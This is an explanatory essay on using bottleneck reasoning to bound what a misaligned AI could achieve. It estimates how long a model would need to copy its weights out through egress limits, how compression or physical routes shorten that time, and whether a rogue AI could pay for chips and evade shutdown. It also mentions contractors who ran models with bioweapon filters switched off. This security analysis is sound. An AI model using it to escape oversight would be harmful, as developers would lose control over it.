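# Finding the binding bottleneck when estimating what a misaligned AI could achieve

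## What a bottleneck is and when it limits what an AI could do

A bottleneck is the step or input that limits a whole process. It is binding when improving anything else makes little difference. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once the planes run out, hiring more pilots does little good. Engineers, economists and military planners have long looked for bottlenecks, and people who assess AI risks now do the same.

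A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A complete estimate of the harm it could do would need a forecast of its aims and abilities, of who would notice, and of how companies and governments would respond. Nobody can put reliable numbers on most of that. A bottleneck seems to make the forecast unnecessary. If the whole scenario has to pass through one narrow step, and someone can measure that step's capacity, then that capacity puts an upper limit on the harm. For example, an engineer can look up the bandwidth of a data centre's network connection.

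This reasoning is useful even when the estimator knows little about the other steps, because they can only make the outcome slower or smaller than the bottleneck allows. It holds only if the AI cannot avoid the bottleneck and the bottleneck's capacity stays roughly what the estimator found.

### Steps in series

A bakery that can mix dough for 300 loaves an hour, bake 100 and pack 250 can produce at most 100 loaves an hour, because steps in series run at the rate of the slowest. A second mixer would not increase output. A second oven would raise it to 200, but a third would raise it only to 250, because packing would then be the bottleneck. The gain from relieving one limit depends on how close the next one is.

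The time needed to finish a single job follows a different rule. When stages follow one another their durations add up, and speeding up some of them leaves the others as they were. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a new tool does 90 of those hours' work a hundred times faster. The 90 hours shrink to 0.9, the other 10 remain, and the job takes 10.9 hours. That is about 9 times faster. An infinitely fast tool would still leave 10 hours. In general, if a share p of the job runs s times faster, then

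speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

and the speedup stays below 1 / (1 − p) however large s becomes.

This is Amdahl's law, though the original paper, a short defense of single-processor machines, contains no equation. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs went on "data management housekeeping", and that this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose design might halve the housekeeping but would very probably not cut it to a third of its size. Because the housekeeping seemed to happen in sequence, extra processors would not speed it up, and this overhead alone would limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one.

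Economists apply the same idea to whole economies. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because humans still have to decide what to compute. Jones calls the steps that hold output back "weak links". In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones said that software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The figure comes from a growth model that Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted to historical US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, and it depends on the model's assumption that software cannot easily replace other kinds of work.

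By the 1980s, Amdahl's law had misled many computer scientists into believing that machines with very large numbers of processors were pointless. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. In three practical applications (stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow), the serial part took 0.4% to 0.8% of the running time. The law allows a speedup of roughly 110 to 200 at those fractions, but Sandia's researchers reported 1,016 to 1,021.

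The formula is correct, but it describes a job of fixed size. Gustafson argued that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a job of fixed size on a bigger machine. People with more processors choose a finer grid or more time steps, so the parallel part of the work grows with the machine while the serial part stays about the same. Gustafson blamed "a misuse of Amdahl's speedup formula" for the field's scepticism. It would be a similar mistake to calculate how long an AI system would need for one particular task and treat the result as a limit on everything the system could do with more resources.

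### Parallel routes

So far every process has had only one path. Now suppose goods can travel from a warehouse to a port by a bridge that carries 50 lorries an hour or a tunnel that carries 30. The bridge can't carry more than 50, but 80 lorries an hour can reach the port if both routes are used. If both routes end at a single gate that admits 60 lorries an hour, only 60 can reach the port, because every lorry must pass through the gate.

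The max-flow min-cut theorem states this for networks of any shape. A cut is a set of links whose removal would separate the start from the destination, and its capacity is the total capacity of those links. By the theorem, the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. A limit on one link therefore bounds the total flow only if every route passes through that link. Otherwise the estimator has to find all the links in the smallest cut and add up their capacities.

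*On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) traces the problem to a secret report that T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote for the US Air Force in 1955 and the Pentagon declassified in 1999. Harris and Ross wanted to know where bombing would do most to stop rail traffic from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. They drew the railways as a network of 44 districts and 105 links. They found a flow of 163,000 tons and a cut across several links with exactly the same capacity, which they labelled "The bottleneck".

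Harris and Ross also criticised most specialists of their day for treating a rail network as a bundle of separate through lines. According to Schrijver, they objected that even with every one of those lines out of action, "there may exist alternative routings which can still move the traffic". Anyone who argues that an AI could not cause some harm because one step is too hard also has to account for alternative routes, but has no map of them. Unknown routes are left out of the sum, which is a particular problem for arguments that a model cannot cause harm.

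Similarly, the probability that every step on a route succeeds cannot exceed the probability of the least likely step, but this limit does not apply to other routes. For example, *Threat Model Literature Review* recounts that Joseph Carlsmith broke the case for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six claims, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplied their probabilities to get 5% by 2070. That figure is a lower bound because the claims carry assumptions that other disaster scenarios would violate, and Carlsmith would have added a couple of percentage points to allow for those scenarios. The review also suggests that splitting a case into many claims may lower the estimate, because people hesitate to assign a probability near 100% to any one claim even when they should.

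### How a limit loosens

Even a step that seems unavoidable may not limit output to its current capacity. The baker whose one oven bakes 100 loaves an hour can sell more than that without buying another oven. The baker can replace some of the scarce input by baking some loaves on a griddle, reduce the oven time needed by making flatter loaves that bake in half the time, or avoid the oven by buying bread from elsewhere.

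Economists, who have studied replacement most closely, call two inputs complements when each is of little use without the other, as with planes and pilots, and substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI systems that help to build better AI systems. In its model, whether a bottleneck exists depends on how complementary the inputs are. Human labour could hold AI research back if AI agents can do only some parts of the work, for instance because they lack "taste" in choosing what to study. Extra computing power would then help the research less and less. If agents could do all the work, a shortage of people would not matter much.

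A permanent bottleneck requires strong assumptions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a stricter definition from the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. For human labour to keep a lasting place when computing power is unlimited, the paper assumes that at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. If the cost is very high but finite, the result holds only if computing power is also limited.

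A dispute about *AI 2027*, a forecast of very fast AI progress, depended on whether a requirement could shrink. The forecasters' median figures implied that humans working alone, without additional computing power, would need well over a century of further research to reach superintelligence. The forecasters expected AI to speed up that research so much that it would take only a few years. The speedup would be modest at first, reach a factor of 5 once an AI could do the best engineers' coding faster and more cheaply, and eventually reach a factor of 2,000. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such speedups require almost every activity in AI research to get faster, and that in practice Amdahl's law often starts to limit progress at speedups as small as twofold.

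The forecasters had anticipated the objection. If experiments take half of researchers' time and AI does not speed them up, Amdahl's law seems to cap the gain at a factor of two. But an AI that chose much better experiments would get more progress out of each one, so the gain could exceed two. The essay replies that research consists of many different activities, and good judgement in one cannot make up for slowness in all the others. That seems a fair point about any particular speedup factor. In the discussion below the essay, though, its author conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misreading of the forecasters' milestones, which they had meant to cover nearly everything a researcher does. The two sides had disagreed less about the law than about which tasks AI would not speed up.

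Amdahl was less pessimistic about bottlenecks than his law's reputation suggests. He wrote in 1967 that it is hard at any given time to foresee how engineers will get past the existing bottlenecks, since they would already have removed the easy ones, but that they had repeatedly succeeded. So if an estimator sees no way around a limit today, that is some evidence that the limit will hold for the next year or so, but weaker evidence that it will hold for the next ten.

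### Upper bounds and best guesses

An upper bound is a figure the outcome cannot exceed, while a best guess is the figure the estimator expects. Regulators of toxic chemicals have had to distinguish the two for decades, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines separate terms for them in its glossary. A "bounding estimate" is higher than the exposure of even the most exposed person, and it supports statements that exposure is "not greater than" some level. A "central tendency" estimate describes the middle of the range. A "high-end" estimate describes exposures above roughly the 90th percentile but no higher than that of the most exposed real person. The EPA (2015) adds that bounding estimates are deliberately too high and that assessors should not present them as high-end estimates.

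People can make two opposite mistakes when reasoning about bottlenecks. One is to treat a maximum as a forecast. For example, someone may calculate the most that a network link could carry and expect that much, although slower steps elsewhere would keep the real figure far below it. The other mistake, which is worse for safety, is to treat how long a step usually takes, or how often people fail at it, as a limit on what is possible. A bakery that has never sold more than 80 loaves in an hour may be able to sell more.

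A physical limit can give a true upper bound on what an AI could do, because no amount of skill gets round it. A limit of skill or custom (few people know how, the law forbids it, nobody has bothered) only describes what has held people back so far. But physical limits are often too far away to be informative. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* guesses that a model of the GPT-6 generation would learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than a human does over a lifetime, if each of its computations were as useful as one of the brain's. On that guess, the physical limit on learning efficiency is at least 100,000 times above present practice, since the brain is not optimal either, but this tells us very little about what AI could do in the next few years.

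### Amodei's limiting factors

The best-known list of what could hold back a very capable AI comes from Amodei. The essay is about benefits, chiefly in medicine and economic development, and it takes a position between two extremes: that superhuman intelligence would transform the world within days, and that it would add almost nothing. Amodei proposes to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. The returns are low wherever something other than intelligence is binding. The essay offers five candidates, as a guess:

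- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, people take time to answer, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
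- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, clinical trial requirements, habits and the behaviour of governments all slow things down.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for every bit erased.

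Amodei thinks that all of these constraints except physical laws may loosen over time. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what once took live animals, build an instrument that collects the missing data, or improve the way clinical trials work. In this account, intelligence is "heavily bottlenecked" at first but gradually finds ways around the other factors. Amodei sees the order and pace of these changes as the key question, and Amodei's expectation of large medical progress within five to ten years depends on the answer.

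Some readers still thought the list was too confident. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asked how anyone could be sure that most of these bottlenecks could not be worked around, given how much more capable AI systems might become and how much computing power they might have. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that AI will probably help to build stronger AI, but he expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will limit it. Neither he nor the commenter offers measurements, so the list is a good guide to where to look for bottlenecks but does not establish how much any of them would limit an AI.

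Human constraints, one of the limits Amodei lists, also work differently when the subject is harm. He counts them as a limit partly because an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people, and he remarks that an unaligned one brings the discussion back to risks. An AI that does not care about the law has no reason to wait for a clinical trial, as a drug developer must, although it may face a different kind of constraint in having to avoid getting caught.

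### From misuse to misalignment

Most published estimates of harm from AI concern misuse, in which a person uses an AI system as a tool. They typically measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than with the tools they had before. These estimates don't carry over directly to a misaligned AI pursuing its own goals, because the AI starts out short of different things than a person misusing AI does.

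A human attacker can do physical tasks such as signing for a parcel or walking into a building, but usually lacks expertise, time and trustworthy colleagues. Amodei describes a "powerful AI" with roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It would be more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would run as millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, though it could operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and give directions to people. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later essay on risks, starts from the same definition. A shortage of expert labour might not limit such a system at all, but an errand that a person would do without thinking could. Laboratory skill falls between the two, since an AI might know what to do and still need a person to do it.

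Having many copies helps most where work divides into independent pieces. A million copies can examine a million documents at once, but they cannot make a cell culture grow faster or a person answer an email sooner, so Amdahl's law applies to them as it does to processors. Gustafson's correction also applies, because the copies need not all work on one fixed task. They could pursue many routes at the same time, including some that a single attacker would never have had time to try.

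A thief who wants a company's AI model has to get its weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model) out of the company. A misaligned AI might do the same, but it might not need to. *Threat Model Literature Review* summarises a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which an AI company trains a model that only appears safe, then deploys many copies of it to automate scientific research. Because the company itself deploys the copies, a limit on how fast anyone could copy the weights out would not constrain what they do.

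Bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits may slow its harms less. Jones argues that weak links could even speed up the risks, because a process that needs every step to work is easy to disrupt by damaging one of them. For example, a bad actor with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering might do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones's example involves human misuse, but the argument also applies to a misaligned AI acting on its own. Slow economic effects therefore don't guarantee that AI's harms will also arrive slowly. The attack itself is not necessarily easy, because the attacker, whether human or AI, also has to complete a chain of steps.

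## How long it would take to copy a model out of a data centre

The simplest estimate of this kind concerns self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. If the weights leave over a network, then

time to copy = size of the weights / permitted rate of outgoing data

A 1,000-gigabyte file needs at least ten days to leave through a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a day. Unless they can shrink the file, neither a human thief nor an AI can shorten that time by being cleverer or by taking over more of the machines behind the connection. Security engineers call outgoing data "egress", and a cap on it is an egress limit or upload limit.

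The method suits model weights because they are large. Most secrets worth stealing, such as source code or a dissident's emails, are so small that a thief could copy them out under any limit that still lets a business function. The weights of a leading model take up at least a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), and Anthropic described its own as "multi-terabyte" in a February 2026 risk report.

A company that sells access to a model can't set the limit on outgoing data at zero, because customers have to receive their answers. Customers' questions are incoming data, so they don't count towards the limit. The lowest workable limit is the volume of text the model writes for people outside, plus some room for busy periods. Companies rarely publish that volume, so outsiders have to guess it.

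### The assumed rate decides the answer

Three published estimates, all from online discussions of how to protect weights, show how much depends on the guess.

| Size of the weights | Outgoing data allowed | What the allowance covers | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 1 gigabyte a day | Only data that no filter checks | 2,000 days |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 800 gigabytes a day | All traffic, with room for growth | 1.25 days |
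| About 1 terabyte | About 1 terabyte a day | One company's text output | About 1 day |

The sizes differ by a factor of two and the rates by a factor of about a thousand, so nearly all of the disagreement is about the rate.

The 2,000-day figure is for GPT-4, and it measures something slightly different from the other two because its limit of 1 gigabyte a day applies only to data that skips a filter. Most outgoing data would pass through the filter, which checks whether it reads like ordinary language, so total traffic could be far larger. The estimate holds only if nobody can disguise weights as language well enough to fool the filter.

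The 1.25-day figure began with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in February 2024 that ChatGPT was generating 100 billion words a day, or about 200 gigabytes of text. One reader asked why the assumed limit was 800 gigabytes a day, four times as high, and added that the traffic was presumably split over several data centres. Each could have its own lower limit, which might stretch the copying time from one day to ten. The reply was that the 800 gigabytes mostly allowed for growth. Google had processed about 500 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month in May 2025 and about 1,000 trillion in July. If a tenth of those were output and Google had ten data centres, each would have been sending out 700 gigabytes a day by July, and a simple extrapolation put the figure about six times higher five months later.

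Splitting the traffic does lower each site's limit, as the reader said, but growth on that scale would cancel a tenfold gain within months. Splitting also helps only against an attacker confined to one site. Every data centre that serves the model needs a copy of the weights, so the limits add up for an attacker who controls several, as the capacities of the bridge and the tunnel did.

The one-day figure comes from *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a post by a co-author of Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues' paper on compressing language model output. The post estimates OpenAI's output from traffic at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, but makes an arithmetic error. A trillion tokens a day at 2 bytes each is 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes the post gives. Correcting this and keeping the post's other assumptions raises OpenAI's estimated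 output to about 4 terabytes a day and cuts the time to copy a model from a day to about six hours.

The post's author, who does not work at an AI company, presented the numbers as rough and asked for better ones. A commenter suggested that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes per day and that the weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes, and the author largely agreed. Those ranges imply a copying time of about two and a half hours to ten days.

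### Greenblatt's upload limits

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had asked whether a company could do much better than a daily limit. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) considers a cap on the total data the servers send out over a model's working life. If the cap were smaller than the weights, an attacker could not get a full copy out over the network, even with complete control of the servers.

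That would require a model to write less data in its lifetime than its own weights take up. Greenblatt thought this was possible for a company's best model, because a company that expected very heavy use of a model would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. On this argument, the text a model processes for users should be at most ten or a hundred times its training text, and might be less. The argument doesn't work for small, cheap models, which companies build for very heavy use.

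Greenblatt tried the idea on GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose GPT-4's weights take up 1 terabyte and each generation's are ten times larger, so that GPT-6's take up 100 terabytes. Suppose also that GPT-6 writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in all. If the company could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up about 10 terabytes, a tenth as much as the weights.

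The compression would work by prediction. The company keeps the strong model in an inner data centre and puts a weaker model, one it could accept losing, both there and in an outer data centre that deals with customers. At the inner site, the weaker model predicts each next word of the strong model's answer, and the site sends only the information needed to correct those predictions. The outer site makes the same predictions and uses the corrections to reconstruct the full text. Words that the weaker model predicts easily take almost no data to send.

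Fabien Roger tested this for the post with small models and got below 1 bit per token. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up as much space as the weights, so the tenfold margin would be gone.

Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He thought there was about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees.

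Given the figures published since then, a lifetime cap smaller than the weights looks harder to achieve than it did in 2024, but the less ambitious version, a daily limit, is still practical. The commenter who suggested 1 to 10 terabytes for today's weights, far below the 100 terabytes in Greenblatt's example, relied partly on Elon Musk's statements that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and that Grok 5 will have 6 trillion. The same commenter estimated that Google's models were already writing 100 trillion tokens a month in July 2025. None of these figures measure a single model's lifetime output, but they suggest that output has grown much faster than weights.

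Better compression would recover some of the lost time. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed real chatbot conversations to about 18% of their original size with a general-purpose model, and to about 9% with versions of it adapted to particular subjects. On the post's assumptions, compression to 9% would increase the copying time from one day to ten. For maths and coding problems, asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible would increase it to about 20 days.

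Their most extreme scheme resembles Twenty Questions. A small model drafts an answer, asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises the draft. Only the ten answers have to leave the inner data centre, at one bit each. If the scheme always worked, it would increase the time needed to copy out the large model to about 250 days. In tests it closed between 23% and 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier problems and between 7% and 38% on harder ones, so the post does not recommend it for real use yet.

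### A minimum time

All of these times are minimums, because they assume that the attacker uses the whole connection. Removing a terabyte in one day through a connection that carries a terabyte a day would leave no capacity for customers. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* suggested that someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The commenter thought that the amount an attacker could take depended on the spare capacity the limit left for busy periods and on how long an obvious attack could continue. The author agreed and said that the estimate is easy to scale, since an attacker who can use only a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long.

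Greenblatt had also expected attackers to have trouble using most of the bandwidth. They would have to invent a huge amount of fake traffic or hide the data inside real answers, where customers might notice something wrong. A careful attacker might therefore need weeks, but a reckless one might finish copying the weights within a day, and the company's alarms would then come too late to help much.

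Thieves who can copy the weights in minutes will finish before anyone can intervene, but if the limit makes the theft take days or weeks, staff have time to investigate and cut the connection. With good monitoring, thieves might have to copy the weights so slowly that newer models would replace the stolen one before the copy was complete.

The limit is also unusually easy to check. Greenblatt estimates that enforcing it takes fewer than 200 lines of code, or a cable that cannot carry more data than the limit allows. The cable is more secure because its limit is physical, whereas a software limit fails once an attacker controls the machine that enforces it. Greenblatt recommends cables that could not carry the whole model out quickly even if every other safeguard failed. He also recommends several independent meters, some made by different manufacturing processes in case one has a hidden flaw.

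### Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth

Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security than its earlier models. Its more than 100 security measures included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". Most of the measures it described are established practice at other companies, but it called this one more specific to protecting weights. Security systems can block an unusual flow of data that suggests someone is copying a model. Anthropic expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems.

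In other words, it did not say the limits were already that low. It also gave no figure for the rate, so outsiders cannot calculate the copying time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the full report behind the announcement, describes the control as experimental and mentions a benefit unrelated to the size of the weights. To set a limit, staff first had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why, which made them better at detecting intruders.

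The company had human thieves in mind, but the report excludes those working for nation states and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, still excluded both groups and listed bandwidth controls first among its ten most notable protections for weights. It described the controls as making a large theft slower and easier to detect.

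In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the same controls would make it harder for an AI to copy itself and would make it more likely to be caught, for instance by employees who watch for jobs that use unusual amounts of bandwidth. But among its reasons for thinking self-exfiltration unlikely to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic rated its security measures for weights, taken together, as only a "weak" mitigating factor. It put more trust in its monitoring of the model's behaviour, in the absence of any sign that the model had hidden goals that would lead it to try, and in the limited harm it expected an escaped copy to do. Anthropic has published more about bandwidth limits than any other company, but it treats them as one of several modest obstacles, and its safety case does not depend mainly on them.

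An air-gapped network takes an upload limit to its extreme by having no connection to the outside. The 2025 report called bandwidth controls a step in that direction. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". A model that serves the public must still send answers out, so an upload limit would still matter for those systems.

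Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether outgoing text came from a particular set of weights. Such a check could make it harder to pass off other data as the model's answers, which would reduce the share of traffic a thief could use.

### Smaller files

The time also depends on the size of the smallest file that would still be useful to the attacker, which may be much smaller than the file the developer stores. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that weights can be compressed enough to cut the estimated time to send them out from months to days. In 2024, Greenblatt predicted that attackers would compress the weights, and expected this to reduce the time by some constant factor. The factor turned out to be large enough to matter, because a transfer that takes days leaves much less time to respond than one that takes months.

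An attacker might also use the data centre to train a smaller model to imitate the large one, then steal the smaller model. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it would occupy many chips for a long time, and that it was not clearly easier than training a new model elsewhere.

Some valuable files are small to begin with. Many organisations adapt a model with public weights to their own work by training a small add-on, which may be the only secret part. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that it could take 2.4 hours to copy a 100-megabyte add-on out of an office that sends out 1 gigabyte a day. Upload limits help even less with source code or research notes, which might be more useful than an old set of weights to someone trying to build a competing model.

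### Routes that bypass the network

The bound on copying over a network is about as sound as any estimate of what an AI could do, provided that the figure for the model's size is right and the network limit holds. But it doesn't apply to an attacker who carries the weights out of the building on a storage device. Greenblatt acknowledged this and proposed thick walls, a single entrance and searches of everyone who leaves. He thought that forcing thieves to attempt a physical break-in would still be "a big win". This seems right for an AI in particular, since it would need a person or a machine to carry the device.

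AI companies often rent computers in data centres that other firms own, and those firms' staff can have physical access to the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without too much difficulty, though at great risk to the companies' business and reputation. An Anthropic employee gave the impression that Anthropic is highly protected even against partners' staff with physical access, but said they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked this. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its published goals, because it was building more of its own. Its prototypes of isolated networks had not included matching physical controls.

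Hackers who broke into a data centre could also misuse a model without moving it, by running it there without supervision. Greenblatt considered this probably much less bad than losing the weights but still a potential source of huge problems. In a milder case that has already happened, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. Anthropic confirmed this after a tip in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave them access to several models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

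Nobody took any weights. An upload limit would not have stopped the contractors, because each answer they received was ordinary outgoing text. It also would not stop a misaligned AI that acted through agents calling a model over the internet, or through the work it already does inside the company.

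## Money, hardware and shutdown as limits on an AI outside its developer's control

An AI that had copied its weights out of a company would still need advanced chips to run on, a way to pay for or take them, and a way to keep people from switching it off. Researchers call the ability to do all this without human help "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). A long public argument about ARA followed Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), a post by a researcher at a Paris AI safety centre. The participants had similar views of what a rogue AI would have to do, but they disagreed about which part would be hardest, and so about whether the scenario deserved much attention.

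### Earning enough to pay for chips

Segerie thought one of the main variables was whether an AI could pay for its own chips. If a chip costs $1 an hour to rent, an AI that reliably earns $1 an hour with it can keep itself running. One that earns more can rent a second chip and run a second copy, and the number of copies then grows exponentially for a while. Segerie expected the growth to level off, but thought even a stable population might be as hard to get rid of as an endemic virus.

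In this argument, a rogue AI runs out of funds if it earns too little, but money more or less stops limiting it once its income passes a threshold. In 2024 there was little sign that any model was close to that threshold. Segerie cited GPT-4's results on about a dozen tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, treated as signs of ARA. With simple tools, GPT-4 had completed a few of them, but not reliably. METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk wrote in another discussion that most people manage to find and do paid work, much of it digital, and that he would bet strongly on the average person against the average agent built on GPT-4, even if both had the same support.

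Anthropic has since tested whether a model could earn money lawfully. In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, the company and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people filled the fridge. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, let customers talk it into discounts, and at one point told people to pay into an account that did not exist.

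The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and a second agent acting as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. But the agent was still easy to fool. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*, which had one of the machines in its newsroom, persuaded the agent to give away most of its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

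These results are at least a year old, and the models have improved a great deal since. They are also only loosely related to Segerie's threshold. Anthropic supplied the premises, the model and friendly customers, and people did the physical work, so a profitable week selling snacks does not show that the agent could have paid for its own chips. Its losses also don't show that it couldn't have done so in another business.

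A commenter on Segerie's post made an economic objection that does not depend on how good the models are. If AI agents can earn more than they cost to run, ordinary companies will deploy them first and keep the profit. Competition between those companies will push the price of AI services down, or the price of computing up, until agents earn about what they cost to run. A rogue AI selling the same services would then have no profit left to fund its growth. In 2026 another forum commenter illustrated the point with GPT-3. In 2011, when its closest rivals were very crude text generators, it could probably have made someone a millionaire. A business built on it today would immediately lose to competitors using better models.

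This seems to me the best argument for money as a lasting bottleneck, but it covers only lawful trade in a competitive market, not fraud, theft or donations from sympathetic people. The first commenter was not reassured, because the companies that competed away a rogue AI's income would do so by building agents that earn money, rent servers and start new copies of themselves, with no obvious point when anyone would tell them to stop.

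### Chips that have to work together

Wijk assumed that rogue agents had money and listed three other obstacles: getting chips, setting them up, and evading people trying to shut the agents down. Wijk thought that so many untracked chips were already in circulation that keeping rogue agents from getting any would take an extraordinary effort. But Wijk did not think they could get very many, because the world could probably shut them out of most of the supply. Their position would also get worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully.

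A few chips of the wrong kind, or in the wrong places, may not be much use. A large model writes one token at a time, and to do this at a reasonable speed its weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. The biggest models don't fit on one chip, or even in one machine with eight of them. Operators therefore divide the model among several machines, which pass intermediate results to one another for every token. Inside a data centre the connections are fast. Between scattered machines they are slower, in two ways:

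- Latency is the delay before a message arrives. The model can't start on the next token of an answer until it has finished the last one, so every delay between machines makes the answer slower.
- Bandwidth limits how many tokens the whole group of machines can produce, however many answers they work on at once.

Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed the upload limits, made a rough estimate in an exchange with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. Greenblatt supposed that a leading model's weights might take up 5 terabytes in a compact format, so running it would need perhaps eight to twelve machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. An ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte per second might be enough to link them. Individual answers would be slow, but the machines could work on many at once.

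Wijk had done a similar calculation for a 10-terabyte model on 20 machines and found the same connection "sort of borderline". It would probably work, with each machine running at about 20–25% of its capacity. The limit could be much more severe with a less reliable connection, or with a model that uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token, since each machine would then do less computing per message sent.

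Both estimates were quick calculations about hypothetical models, and both assumed expensive machines with good connections. They suggest that a rogue copy of a leading model could run on a modest cluster, but they do not support the idea that one could run across thousands of home computers. Such hardware is still hard to assemble. According to one forum commenter, running the very large open-weight model Kimi K3 on one's own equipment in 2026 was difficult enough to make a person briefly well known online.

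Smaller models avoid most of the problem. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, described research agents that installed a local model on a new machine where they could and otherwise sent requests back to the parent agent's model. The commenter pointed out that such agents would steal all the computing they used. The price of chips and the difficulty of linking them would not limit such an agent, but the weakness of a small model might.

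### Being shut down or left behind

Ngo thought Segerie was worrying about the wrong scenario. Rogue AIs would live at the fringes of society, constantly dodging attempts to find and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improved their models, with far less computing power. If they had large sums to spend, they would also have to fool law enforcement. Ngo wrote that a superintelligence could do all of this. But for models around or slightly above human level, the millions of copies that companies deploy on purpose, including for AI research, seemed to him a much greater concern.

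Greenblatt replied that rogue agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has had. Ngo answered that more labour would make the agents easier to detect. Another participant, Donald Hobson, questioned whether rogue agents would be short of computing power, since an AI that was good enough at hacking might steal more than the law-abiding companies owned. Someone else asked why a rogue AI with those skills would need to improve itself when it could steal the companies' latest work.

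Wijk argued more narrowly that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. Governments have found insurgent groups and hacker networks very hard to eliminate. Wijk explicitly did not claim that such AIs could take over or do significant damage with these skills alone, and agreed with Ngo that they would struggle to compete with companies that had many more chips.

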